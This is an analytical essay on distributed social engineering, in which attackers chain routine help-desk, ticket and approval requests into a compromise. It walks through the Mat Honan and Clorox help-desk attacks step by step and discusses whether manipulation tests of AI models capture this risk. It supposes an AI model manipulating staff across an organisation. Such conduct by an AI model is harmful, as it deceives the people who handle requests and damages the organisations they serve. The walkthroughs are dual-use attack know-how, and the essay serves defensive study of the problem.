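# Distributed social engineering across organizational workflows without persuading any one person

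## Help desks, tickets and approvals as targets

Social engineering means gaining access, information or money by exploiting how people respond to requests or the procedures they follow to handle them. In its best-known form, a caller talks one employee into giving up a password. In distributed social engineering, the attacker instead needs several people or desks to grant separate requests, and none of them decides on the overall outcome.

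Suppose a thief wants to steal a small landscape from a museum. On Monday, the thief sends the loans office a new contact address for a partner gallery, and the office updates its file. On Tuesday, the thief asks the storeroom to crate the painting for a loan already on the calendar, and the staff crate it. On Wednesday, at the thief's request, the front desk adds a courier to the next day's visitor list. On Thursday, a guard finds the courier's name on the list, checks the crate's label against the paperwork and opens the loading bay. Anyone at the museum would have refused to hand a painting to a stranger, but each person got only a small job of the kind they do every week, and did it properly.

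One common way to test whether an AI model could manipulate people is to measure how far a conversation with it shifts one person's beliefs or actions. A model that does poorly on that measure might still be a threat to an organisation. The museum example gives a reason to think so, but it is made up and proves nothing about real museums. The risk depends on how real organisations handle a request, especially how much each person who handles it can see and how much they take on trust from the person before. This is easiest to follow in a case where nobody is cheating.

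### One honest request

In another invented example, an accountant returns from three months' leave with a new phone. She cannot log in, and her permission to use the system that pays suppliers has lapsed. She calls the help desk, the staff or software that handles support requests.

The US tax agency publishes its help desk rules, which few companies do. The IRS's *Incident Management Process* (2023) divides the work into recording, triage, a severity assessment, troubleshooting, resolution and closure. At a help desk that follows this process, the accountant's call reaches a first-level support specialist, a generalist who works from a library of approved instructions. The specialist first opens a ticket, the record of the request as it passes between people and systems. *Incident and Service Ticket Management Needs Improvement* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax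 (TIGTA), reports that IRS tickets also come from emails, chats and an online portal, and that monitoring software opens some automatically, so the specialist may never hear the requester's voice.

A formula then turns the ticket's impact and urgency into a priority from 1 to 4. An outage that halts critical work for many people is Priority 1, with a target of four hours. A problem that leaves one person unable to work, with no workaround, is Priority 3, with a target of two business days.

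The specialist first has to decide whether the caller really is the accountant. The accountant can't log in with her password alone because her employer uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, and hers was on the old phone. She therefore needs account recovery, the procedure that restores access to someone who can no longer log in normally. Specops, a company that sells identity checks for help desks, points out in Infosecurity Magazine that every login system needs some such procedure because people lose devices and forget passwords.

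NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for government logins, list four ways to recover an account. The user can present a recovery code she saved earlier. The organisation can send a new code to an address it already holds, which expires after ten minutes if sent by text message or 24 hours if sent by email. It can send a code to a trusted associate she named in advance. Or it can repeat part of the identity check it ran when she enrolled. For a typical account with MFA, she needs two codes from different methods, one code plus a login method that still works, or the repeated identity check.

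NIST also permits other methods, such as dealing with an agent of the organisation, provided the organisation bases the choice on a risk analysis and documents it. An accountant who has no codes and phones the help desk would come under that provision. The strength of the check then depends on the procedure her employer wrote down and on whether a specialist with other callers waiting follows it.

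Whatever the recovery method, NIST requires a notice to the account holder, with instructions for anyone who did not request the recovery. The notice is valuable because it goes to the real account holder no matter who made the call, but it can fail if an intruder deletes it. The security company CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes two groups of intruders who took over accounts and deleted the emails that warned the owners.

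The specialist can now restore the accountant's login but not her access to the payments system. That access requires an approval chain, a sequence of people or systems that must each accept a request before it takes effect, so the specialist passes the ticket on. Under the IRS rules, a reassignment should carry a written justification and a statement of what the next person has to do. The accountant's manager sees her name, the name of the system and a line of explanation. He checks that she works for him and that her job calls for the access, then approves the request. An administrator in the finance systems team checks that the approval came from the right manager, switches the access on and notes this in the ticket. The specialist confirms with the accountant that everything works, then closes the ticket.

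The help desk, the manager and the administrator each checked part of the request, but nobody checked all of it. The manager relied on the help desk to identify the caller, and the administrator relied on the manager to decide whether the accountant needed the access. The administrator saw the identity check only as a line of text that somebody else had typed in the ticket. People may not even read the same text. The ticket software that the State of Oklahoma explains to its support staff has one field for work notes and another for comments that are emailed to the customer. Dividing the checks this way is fine for honest requests, and a firm with thousands of employees could hardly function if every approver repeated every earlier check.

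### How well people keep the record

Later approvers rely on what staff record in the ticket, and IRS staff often left information out. TIGTA examined 2,642 closed tickets from the two highest priority levels between April 2023 and September 2024. Staff had reassigned 805 of them (30%), some as many as 11 times, without documenting the reason. They had closed 2,556 (97%) without getting the user's agreement, and 2,133 (81%) lacked a required entry identifying the affected system. TIGTA had reported similar lapses in 2022, and the IRS had responded with training. The agency then moved to new ticket software but did not set it up to validate entries in the reassignment field.

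In the same period, the IRS accumulated another 19,968 false-alarm tickets in those two priorities because monitoring software flagged machines that were down on purpose. Employees had to review and close them all. TIGTA warned that so many needless tickets can undermine employees' confidence and slow their response to genuine ones.

This evidence concerns one agency's record-keeping during outages. TIGTA was not looking for attacks, and a locked-out accountant's request would not be a Priority 1 ticket. But these were the tickets with the most at stake, and nearly a third of them had been transferred between desks with no reason recorded, so staff who received one could not have learned from it why it was sent to them.

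### Why organisations divide the work, and why they hurry

Some of the division is specialisation, such as second-level support, which exists because the first level cannot know every system. The rest is for security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive action among people so that no one can complete it alone. The accountant, for example, can enter a payment to a supplier, but a colleague has to release it. Under dual authorisation, a stricter version, a command runs only after two authorised people approve it. The catalogue also includes least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their tasks require, which is why the help desk specialist could not open the payments system.

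NIST says that separation of duties reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", and that dual authorisation reduces the risk from insiders. These rules protect firms by forcing a crooked employee to recruit a second one, but the museum thief recruited nobody. NIST does note that violations of separation can span several systems, and it expects organisations to consider all their systems together when they set the policy.

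A help desk exists to get people working again, and the IRS says its process aims to restore service as quickly as possible. Its examples of key measurements include missed deadlines, average time to resolution, how accurately staff categorise problems, quality reviews of tickets in the top two priorities, and customer satisfaction surveys. None of these measurements covers how often the desk helped the wrong person, though a security team may track that elsewhere. Staff therefore have more incentive to be quick than careful, because keeping an honest caller waiting hurts their figures at once, while quickly helping a fraud looks like good work until somebody finds out.

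Scammers also benefit because most people like to be helpful. Danielle Lemons, vice president of operations at the IT services firm DirecTech, told the trade publication IT Brew about a scammer who posed as the firm's chief executive, first by email and then by phone. The receptionist was ready to buy the $500 in gift cards the caller wanted. Lemons said employees who hear what sounds like a colleague or client want to get the job done and "don't want to put them on hold." DirecTech now has its staff verify who is asking by calling back on a second, internal channel.

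NIST expects account recovery to be infrequent and less convenient than an ordinary login, and accepts that it may involve long waits. But a help desk with a deadline, a satisfaction survey and a queue has good reason to make recovery quick. Specops describes the same tension in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anatomy of a Service Desk Social Engineering Attack*, and adds that each request an attacker makes, such as a password reset or the enrolment of a new MFA device, looks legitimate in isolation.

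### How often attackers use the phone

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes a criminal group that impersonated employees and asked help desk staff to reset passwords and change MFA settings. Mandiant calls the group UNC3944, and it overlaps with the one the press calls Scattered Spider. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, voice phishing (social engineering by phone, or "vishing") accounts for 11% of the 2025 intrusions in which investigators could identify how the attackers got in. It ranked second, behind the exploitation of software flaws at 32%. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 22% in 2022.

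CrowdStrike reports a similar shift. It detected twice as many intrusions that probably began with voice phishing in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, after a 134% rise between 2024 and 2025. Both companies count what they see in their own investigations or their customers' systems, so neither figure is a rate for organisations in general. But the two firms have separate data, so their agreement suggests that the shift is real.

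Neither figure is much use for measuring distributed attacks, because both cover all voice-based attacks. Mandiant's 11% includes a long campaign in which callers convinced employees to hand over credentials and authorise a doctored version of a business application. In CrowdStrike's main cases, the caller poses as IT staff and rings an employee, which is the reverse of a help desk attack. In one of these cases, the intruders went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. An attack like that can succeed by persuading a single person, which is the skill a one-on-one test is meant to measure.

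Both companies classify intrusions by how the intruder first got in, which would hide a distributed attack. An intruder who phoned one help desk and then sent requests to four other departments would be counted once, under the phone call. If the intruder sent every request through an online portal instead, the intrusion would not be counted among the voice cases. Neither company reports what share of these intrusions were distributed, so it could be large or close to zero.

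## What it means to say that nobody was persuaded

An investigator would have to define distributed attacks before counting them, and the obvious definition, that they succeed without persuading anyone, has a problem. In the museum theft, which is supposed to be such an attack, the loans office, the storeroom and the front desk each did something because the thief asked. By at least one respectable definition of persuasion, the thief persuaded all three within a week.

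### A definition that covers every request

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a large experiment on whether an AI can shift people's beliefs and actions in conversation. It defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion works through facts and reasons that the person is free to weigh. Manipulation is persuasion that gets around the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The paper distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly narrows someone's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are arranged.

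The thief asks the clerk at the museum's front desk to add a courier to the visitor list. This request is persuasion because it aims to influence the clerk's behaviour. It is also deception, and therefore manipulation, because it leads the clerk to believe that the courier is coming for a genuine loan. By these definitions, the thief manipulated three departments, and the claim that nobody was persuaded is false.

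The definition is broad enough to cover a diner who asks a neighbour for the salt, since the diner is trying to change the neighbour's behaviour. That breadth is a weak objection to it, because a developer checking whether its AI model could do harm would not want to overlook a model that got people to act by asking plainly instead of by arguing.

Akbulut and colleagues also use a narrower idea of manipulation in the same paper. When explaining why automated benchmarks can't settle the matter, they write that manipulation succeeds only if a person "actually changes their view". This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which also covers behaviour. The clerk thought that couriers with a scheduled pickup belonged on the list both before and after the thief's message. The message only gave her one supposed fact, that a certain courier was due on Thursday. If picking up a fact counts as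 changing one's view, the narrower idea isn't narrow at all. Otherwise, the thief changed what the clerk did without changing her view, so the attempt to manipulate her succeeded under the paper's definition but failed under the narrower idea.

A better reply to the objection is that the thief persuaded the clerk that a courier was coming, but the question of whether a stranger should leave with a painting never came up. The same is true of the loans office and the storeroom. The objection is therefore right that people were persuaded of something, but the thief still persuaded nobody to hand over the painting, and that is the only sense of "nobody was persuaded" worth defending.

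### Routine compliance

The thief relied mostly on routine compliance, which means granting a request because it is one's job to grant requests of that kind.

One way to distinguish routine compliance from persuasion in the everyday sense is to ask whether a bare request would also have worked. Suppose the courier's name had reached the front desk on a standard form, correctly filled in, with no greeting or explanation. If the clerk would still have added the name, she complied routinely, and the wording of the thief's message made no difference. She was persuaded if she would have turned down the form but agreed because the message was warm and plausible. An attacker relying on routine compliance gains nothing from eloquence but might gain a lot from knowing which form to fill in.

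The comparison isolates the effect of the wording, but a bare form with a false name on it is still a lie. The request is usually both "routine", which explains why the clerk said yes, and "deceptive", which describes what the thief did.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation, and the museum case fits this distinction badly. They hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it bypasses a person's judgement, but that its outcome is harmful only if the change is "detrimental to the target's self-interest". The front desk clerk loses nothing by adding a name to a list. The museum loses a painting, but the thief wrote only to its employees. Someone who looked only for harm to those three employees, who were each mildly misled, would miss the theft.

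### Three ways to read the phrase

Even with the terms settled, people could mean quite different things by saying that an attacker persuaded nobody.

On a strict reading, "nobody was persuaded" means that nobody gained a false belief. The museum theft does not meet this standard, because the loans office believes that the new address belongs to the partner gallery. A busy clerk might process the message without thinking about its sender, but she would still name the gallery without hesitating if a colleague asked who had sent it, and most people would call that a belief.

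The strict reading does fit some cases. Software may grant the request, as when an online form resets a password once the right fields match, so there is nobody to deceive. Or the attacker may ask honestly for information that anyone can have, such as the loading bay's hours or the name of the person who runs the loans office. An attack could in principle consist only of such steps, but the organisation would have to give away something valuable, in harmless pieces, to strangers who never lie about who they are. Attackers find impersonation so useful that a definition excluding it would leave very little to study.

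On a middle reading, people accept a routine falsehood, usually about who is asking, but they stay within procedure and never consider the outcome. The museum staff fit this description. So does much of what happened in 2012, when callers posing as the journalist Mat Honan contacted support staff at Amazon and Apple. This reading is compatible with the DeepMind definitions because the attacker still deceives people. "Nobody was persuaded" then means only that nobody weighed the result and agreed to it.

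Read loosely, "nobody was persuaded" means that the attacker talked nobody into the whole plan, even if the attacker talked someone out of a rule. This reading is too broad. Suppose the museum closes its visitor list at five o'clock, and the thief phones at ten past and pleads until the clerk adds the courier. The clerk still knows nothing about the painting, but she has been persuaded in the ordinary sense to bend a rule, and a charming caller would have been more likely to succeed than a form. Hardly any fraud victim understands the whole plan, so most successful frauds would also count as persuading nobody.

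The middle reading is the useful one because it describes something that actually happens to people and excludes cases where a good talker wears somebody down.

### A working definition

Built on the middle reading, a definition of a distributed attack needs three conditions:

1. The compromise needs at least two acts, which different people or desks grant separately.
2. Each act looks ordinary, given what the person who grants it can see.
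3. Nobody who grants an act decides on the outcome.

All three sound simple, and all three need some repair before they can sort real cases.

The word "needs" matters in the first condition because an attacker may contact 50 people and need only one of them. A grant is necessary if the attack would fail without it. Without the front desk's entry, the guard would find no courier on the list and the loading bay would stay shut, so that grant was necessary. If the thief could have managed without the new address, the loans office was not part of the attack in the relevant sense, however much it helped. This test applies only to the route the attacker actually took. If the front desk had refused, the thief might have found another way in, but that would have been a different attack.

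"Separately" matters too. If someone in the storeroom had mentioned the crate to someone at the front desk, they might have realized what was happening. Two agents on the same help desk can count as separate if neither knows about the other's call. If the ticket shows the second agent everything the first one did, the second agent should be able to see that the series of requests is odd.

The second condition depends on what "ordinary" means. It could mean what the written procedure allows or what people habitually do, and these can be very different. The IRS staff whose tickets TIGTA audited skipped the user's agreement so often that skipping it was normal. If habit were the standard, every fraudulent request would look ordinary at a desk that never checked anyone's identity, and the definition would cover plain carelessness. The procedure is a better standard, so an act is ordinary if a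 colleague doing the job properly, with the same information, would have done the same.

"The same information" has to include whatever the procedure tells the person to look up. Otherwise an approver could make any request look ordinary by not opening the file. The phrase doesn't cover things the person had no way to find out, so the condition depends on how the organisation arranges its records. The same requests could be a distributed attack at a firm where approvers see one line of text, but a series of mistakes by individual approvers at a firm where they see the full history.

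The third condition risks being trivial. The DirecTech receptionist who nearly bought gift cards for a fake chief executive did not intend to pay a scammer. If the outcome is described as "a theft", the condition holds for that receptionist and for nearly every other fraud victim, so it doesn't distinguish distributed social engineering from ordinary fraud.

The remedy is to describe the outcome in words the victim would have accepted at the time. In the gift card case, the outcome is that the person on the phone gets $500 in gift cards. The receptionist was about to decide that, so the condition fails, as it should.

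At the museum, the outcome is that the painting leaves with this courier. The guard is the hardest person to describe as unpersuaded, because the guard opened the loading bay and watched it happen. But the guard only had to check that a name was on a list and that a label matched some paperwork, and the rule was to open the door if both were correct. Neither the guard nor anyone else had to decide whether this painting should go to this courier.

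Some real guards would wonder about the pickup anyway, and a guard with the authority to stop one that felt wrong has some share in the decision. So the third condition can be met to different degrees, and the last person in a chain will usually come closest to breaking it.

### Clorox and its help desk

A lawsuit over a real attack shows how messy the sorting can get. In July 2025, Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued Cognizant, the IT company that ran its help desk, over an August 2023 cyberattack. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint in detail, though Clorox redacted parts of it. The events below are Clorox's allegations, and no court has yet found them true.

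Clorox says it had given the desk clear rules. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), agents were supposed to send anyone who needed a new password to MyID, a tool that verified employees and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to check the caller's MyID username and manager's name before resetting anything, then email both the employee and the manager afterwards.

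Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, posing as a Clorox employee, and asked for a password reset. The agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said that the employee's MFA wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In two more calls that day, the desk reset the MFA and the password a second time. At the caller's request, it also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox says that nobody verified the caller at any point or sent the emails.

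The intruder allegedly used this account to explore the network and identify a second employee, who worked in IT security. Two more calls to the desk got that employee's MFA reset, and the second account had privileged access. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion within about three hours but still had to take its systems offline and stop manufacturing. It puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs, with most of the rest from lost business.

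Cognizant told reporters that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it had reasonably performed them, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's own security system "inept". Cognizant did not claim in the statement that the agents had checked who was calling.

Clorox's suit against Cognizant is still at an early stage. Clorox originally claimed that Cognizant broke their contract, failed to deal fairly and in good faith under it, was grossly negligent, and intentionally misrepresented the facts, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. In March 2026 a California judge threw out the misrepresentation claim but let most of the case go ahead, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026).

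In the best-known sentence of its complaint, Clorox says that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques." This is weak evidence that none of the agents was persuaded. Clorox is suing for gross negligence, and the desk would look less negligent if a brilliant con artist had fooled it. The sentence also rules out only an *elaborate* ploy, and Clorox's own account includes a simple one, in which the caller pretended to be somebody else.

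The strict reading therefore doesn't fit. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one of the transcripts, in which the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect." Taken literally, that was probably true. The caller's implied identity was false, and the agent seems to have accepted it without thinking about it.

The middle reading doesn't fit either, because the agents allegedly broke procedure on every call. The loose reading allows for broken rules, but only when someone talks the agent out of following them. In the published extracts, the agent never brings the rule up, so the caller didn't have to argue against it.

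Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who was not involved in the case, drew a similar line when reporters asked her about it. Insurance Journal quotes her as saying that if the callers only had to ask, "that's not social engineering" but negligence. She seems to reserve the term for something that takes more skill, though in its broader sense it also covers asking careless staff for a password. Reynolds also warned that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts, and that an easy success doesn't prove the callers lacked skill, saying they "just tried what typically works."

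The case only partly fits the working definition. The attacker apparently needed access to two accounts, because the first lacked the necessary privileges and the attacker used it to find the second. It is less clear that different people granted that access. The passages The Record quotes refer to "the Agent" throughout the calls about the first employee, while SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* describes several calls and "employees" in the plural. The case meets the third condition fairly well, because an agent who reset a login gave a caller control of one account, and nobody at the desk was deciding whether to open up the whole network.

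If Clorox is right, the attack fails the second condition, because the requests were not ordinary and a colleague doing the job properly would have refused the first reset. On that account, the attack was not distributed, since the same check failed repeatedly. The remedy is to make the desk follow its existing rule, which is simpler than fixing a process in which several checks each succeed and still let an attacker through.

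### Attacks that only look distributed

The Clorox case at least comes close to being an attack in which nobody was persuaded. Many attacks that involve several people or several messages don't, including most of those that Cisco's security research group, Talos, described in the autumn of 2026. Johnson (2026), in *IR trends Q3 2026*, reported for Talos that attackers were impersonating IT help desks in phone calls and that ransomware made up a growing share of Talos's cases. The roles were reversed in the Clorox calls, where the caller allegedly posed as an employee.

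Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* adds details from an interview with Johnson. The attackers contacted employees by phone, email and Microsoft Teams and talked them into opening remote access sessions, which let an outsider control the employee's computer. They knew names and email addresses and had a general idea of how IT support works, but they showed no sign of having studied their victims in depth. In one case, an employee started a session after a phone call, and the intruders then stole data over several days and deployed ransomware. Talos could not confirm what the caller said, so even in this case it is unclear how much persuading the employee needed.

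These attacks fail the first condition because the intruder needed only one employee to agree. Johnson said that the attackers seemed to be looking for any susceptible user. One attacker sent two waves of phishing messages, probably expecting at least one recipient to fall for them. Such a campaign may reach far more people than the museum thief did, but it doesn't need all of them to comply.

Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 5% chance of opening a remote session for a stranger, and that their answers are independent. An attacker who tries 40 employees and needs only one of them has an 87% chance of success. An attacker who needs four particular people to say yes, at the same 5% each, succeeds about once in 160,000 attempts. To do roughly as well as the first, the second attacker needs requests that each person grants about 95% of the time, which gives an 81% chance of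 getting all four. The second attacker therefore has to find requests that hardly anyone would refuse, which is why the first two conditions of the definition tend to occur together in practice.

An attack that uses phone, email and Teams is still conventional if all the messages lead up to one decision by one person. The extra messages help persuade that person. An employee who gets an email about a computer problem and then a call about the same problem may find the story more believable, because the two messages seem to confirm each other.

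An attacker can also put a series of growing requests to the same person. The first is a small favour, the next is slightly larger, and by the fifth the person is doing something they would have refused at the start. That person has seen every step and could add them up, so the attack isn't distributed, even though no single step decides the outcome. Clorox makes this point about its first alleged call, arguing that the agent should have been suspicious when a caller who had no password for two systems turned out to have an MFA problem as well. If the attacker instead takes each step to a different agent, and the desk's records don't connect the calls, nobody can notice the pattern, and the same requests become a distributed attack.

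Collusion is easier to distinguish from this kind of attack. Two employees who agree to steal from their firm can defeat a separation of duties, and each grants a separate act. But both know the outcome and have chosen it, so the third condition fails. An insider may not need a partner. Help Net Security mentions a Talos case in which someone who had got a job under false credentials used the job's privileged access to install AI coding tools. Investigators found no malicious activity or data theft, but the person could have used that access to do damage without anyone else's approval.

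An insider can also take the museum thief's role. Suppose a dishonest accountant sends one request to the help desk, another to the team that keeps supplier records and a third to her manager, and all three approve in good faith. She knows what the requests will achieve together, but she grants none of them, so all three conditions can still hold. If she also releases the payment herself, one of the people granting the necessary acts has decided on the outcome, and the attack no longer fits the definition.

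## How permitted requests add up to a compromise

The 2012 attack on Mat Honan, a senior writer at the technology magazine Wired, fits the definition better than the Clorox case and is better documented. An attacker called Phobia contacted Honan and explained the attack in return for a promise not to press charges. Honan (2012) presents this explanation in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking*, alongside Apple's call records, emails in his inbox and tests that Wired ran on other accounts. Phobia is the only source for some details, such as the motive. Phobia claimed that there were two attackers, but Honan told the news organisation ProPublica that there could have been one or ten.

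### From a website to a Twitter account

Phobia said they wanted Honan's Twitter name, @mat, because it was short. The Twitter profile linked to Honan's website, where they found his Gmail address. Phobia typed that address into Google's account recovery page, which displayed Honan's backup email address with most of the letters hidden. The address was still easy to guess, and it ended in me.com, which meant Honan had an Apple account.

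Phobia believed that Apple's phone support would let a caller into such an account if the caller gave a billing address and the last four digits of a credit card. The billing address was in the public registration record for Honan's website. Getting the four digits took three steps at Amazon, which Phobia said a partner carried out.

In the first step, a caller posing as Honan asked Amazon to add a credit card to Honan's account. Amazon required only a name, an email address and a billing address. This is understandable, because a stranger who added a card would seem to be paying for the account holder's purchases.

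The caller then hung up, rang again and claimed to have lost access to the account. This time Amazon also asked for the number of a card on file. The caller gave the number from the first call, and Amazon agreed to add a new email address. The attackers could pass this check because they had chosen the card number themselves on the first call. Asking for a card number is a sensible way to check a customer who can't log in, since strangers don't usually have it.

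The third step didn't involve any staff. Amazon's website sent a password reset to the new email address, the attackers logged in, and the account page listed the last four digits of Honan's real cards. Showing these digits was ordinary too. The Register's *Amazon exploited by hacker in scribe's epic Apple iCloud pwn* notes that retailers normally show only those four digits, and a thief can't buy anything with them.

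At 4:33 p.m. on Friday 3 August, somebody phoned Apple's support line claiming to be Honan and said he couldn't get into his me.com email. The caller failed to answer Honan's security questions, but Apple accepted the billing address and the four digits instead and issued a temporary password. To Apple, this looked like an ordinary customer locked out of an email account, and the support agent had no reason to know which other accounts depended on it.

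Honan's Gmail account used his me.com address as its backup, so Google's password recovery email arrived there at 4:52. Two minutes later, the attackers had changed the Gmail password. They took over the Twitter account at 5:02. To stop Honan from getting back in, they also deleted his Google account and used Apple's tool for finding lost devices to erase his phone, tablet and laptop. By 5:12, 39 minutes after the call to Apple, they were boasting about the attack on his Twitter feed. The laptop held more than a year of family photos that Honan had not backed up. He wrote in *How DriveSavers Got My Data Back* that a data recovery company later restored most of the laptop's contents.

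### Did Apple's staff break the rules?

Apple told Wired that its "own internal policies were not followed completely." If so, the request to Apple was not ordinary in the definition's sense, and allegedly neither were the Clorox requests.

Honan had several reasons to doubt it. Apple's support staff told him twice that weekend that a caller needed only the account's email address, the billing address and the four digits. When he had called Apple himself that Friday, the agent had misheard his name and opened the account of a Mr. Herman. Honan couldn't answer the security questions, so the agent asked for a billing address and four card digits instead. On Monday, Wired used the same information to get into a different account. An unnamed Apple employee also told Wired that an agent who issued a password on that information would "absolutely" have been within the guidelines, according to AppleInsider's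 *Apple reportedly puts hold on over-the-phone password resets in response to hack*.

The evidence supports Honan's account. Over four days, several agents treated the fallback as the procedure, and one of them applied it to a genuine customer. Apple may have had a stricter written policy that its phone staff didn't know about, though its statement didn't identify the policy. But as Honan points out, if the staff didn't know the policy, that would mean the problem was widespread.

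Amazon changed its rules rather than blaming its staff. Customers could no longer change account settings such as credit cards and email addresses by phone. Amazon told GeekWire, a technology news site, that it had closed the hole on Monday afternoon, but its phone agents told Wired that the new rule had arrived on Tuesday morning (quoted in Gruber, 2012). Wired tried the attack again and failed, according to Engadget's *Amazon responds to iCloud account hacking* (2012).

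Apple suspended password resets by phone and promised "even stronger" identity checks when they resumed, according to The Next Web's *Apple confirms Apple ID reset by phone suspended* (2012). Until then, customers had to reset their passwords on a website, according to Apple's statement in HuffPost. The site either sent a reset to another email address on record or asked security questions, which Honan's impostor had been unable to answer.

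Either change would have blocked this route, but Apple's was more thorough. Amazon's change cut off only one source of the four digits, and there are many others, such as Honan's example of a pizza shop that takes card orders by phone. Apple stopped accepting the digits as proof of identity over the phone, wherever the caller had obtained them.

### What an attacker can reach

The attack worked because each grant gave the attackers something that satisfied a later check. A *holding* is any fact an attacker knows or any permission an attacker can use. A *rule* gives a new holding to anyone who presents certain others. Amazon's first rule gave permission to add a card to anyone who presented a name, an email address and a billing address.

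To find everything the attacker could get, start with the initial holdings and add whatever the rules would grant to someone who has them. Then do the same with the longer list, and stop when a round adds nothing new. The final list is the *reachable set*. In symbols, if *H*ₙ is the set of holdings after round *n*, and each rule *r* requires the set *P*ᵣ and grants *g*ᵣ, then

*H*ₙ₊₁ = *H*ₙ ∪ { *g*ᵣ : *P*ᵣ ⊆ *H*ₙ }.

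The starting information is Honan's name and website. The first round adds his Gmail and billing addresses, the fourth adds the card digits, and the seventh adds his Twitter account.

Jin, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *SMS Goes Nuclear*, apply a procedure of this kind to ordinary online accounts. They start with a few accounts an attacker already controls and collect the personal information in them. They check which other accounts that information would unlock, add the information in those accounts, and repeat until they find no more accounts. They also found that companies hide different digits of bank card numbers, so someone with access to several accounts may be able to piece together more of a number than any one company displays.

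Checking each grant separately can't reveal the reachable set, which depends on all the rules together. Suppose one company gives card digits to anyone with a billing address, and another gives account access to anyone with a billing address and card digits. Someone who starts with only the address would get digits they can't use under the first rule alone, and nothing under the second alone. With both rules in force, they can get the digits from the first company and use them to take over the account at the second. Each company could audit its own rule and correctly conclude that it did no harm by itself.

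Alternative ways into an account can also make it less secure. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) models accounts as graphs to score their security. An account that requires several checks together gets the score of the strongest one, while an account that accepts any of several checks gets the score of the weakest. Apple asked for security questions but accepted an address and four digits from people who couldn't answer them, so by this measure the account was only as secure as the fallback, and harder questions would not have helped.

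Computing the reachable set is fairly easy if someone can write down all the rules and the attacker never loses anything they hold. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) uses the second assumption, which it calls monotonicity, to analyse break-ins to computer networks. An earlier method took two hours to analyse five machines and eight kinds of break-in, and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes. The paper's method needs at most 229 nodes for the same problem, one for each relevant fact about the network. It first finds what an attacker can get in one step, then in two, and so on.

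The problem gets much harder when the rules allow new users, files and permissions to be created without limit. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given user could ever acquire a given permission. The proof doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system, so a company may still be able to check its own desks. A more practical obstacle is that nobody may have the full list of rules. In Honan's case, the rules belonged to Amazon, Apple, Google and Twitter, and an auditor at any one of them would have needed to know how the other three treated their customers.

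### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar problem inside a single computer. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file for some of its output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file chose it for the output, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote it.

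Hardy asks who was to blame and can't find a good candidate. The code that saved the compiler's output was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong later when, for an unrelated reason, they gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory. Hardy concludes that the compiler was a deputy with two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given task.

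A support agent is in much the same position. The agent can change an account that the caller can't, and does so on the caller's instructions. Blame is just as hard to assign in Honan's case. Displaying four card digits is harmless until somebody accepts them as proof of identity, so a decision at Apple could make Amazon's account page unsafe without any change at Amazon. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos told The Register that both companies had made the attack too easy, Amazon by letting callers add a card and Apple by trusting the digits.

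Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a token that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write to it. This is hard to copy at a help desk, because account recovery exists for people who have lost whatever proved their permission, and the agent has to act on the company's authority instead. The agent can still treat identifying an account and proving permission to use it as separate tasks. A billing address identifies the account the caller means, but it is poor evidence that the caller owns it.

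The comparison is limited because the Tymshare customer needed only one deputy and one request. Hardy's idea explains how someone without permission can get a single change made through someone who has it. Explaining why a change at Amazon led to the loss of a Twitter account also requires looking at how the grants combine.

### Safe answers that combine into a secret

Database security researchers have studied how answers can be combined when there is no impostor and the user is entitled to every answer. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) divide the relevant facts into those a user knows and those the user is not allowed to know. Each answer adds to what the user knows, and the database is compromised once that includes a fact the user is not allowed to know.

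Their example is a list of nine political donors. Users can ask for the total given by a group of donors, but never for one donor's gift. Suppose a user already knows that donor 1 gave $60,000. The user asks for the total from the sugar industry (donors 4, 5 and 6) and gets $120,000, then asks for the total from the Northeast (donors 1, 4 and 5) and gets $90,000. Neither total alone reveals another donor's gift, but subtracting the second from the first removes donors 4 and 5 and shows that donor 6 gave $30,000 more than donor 1, or $90,000.

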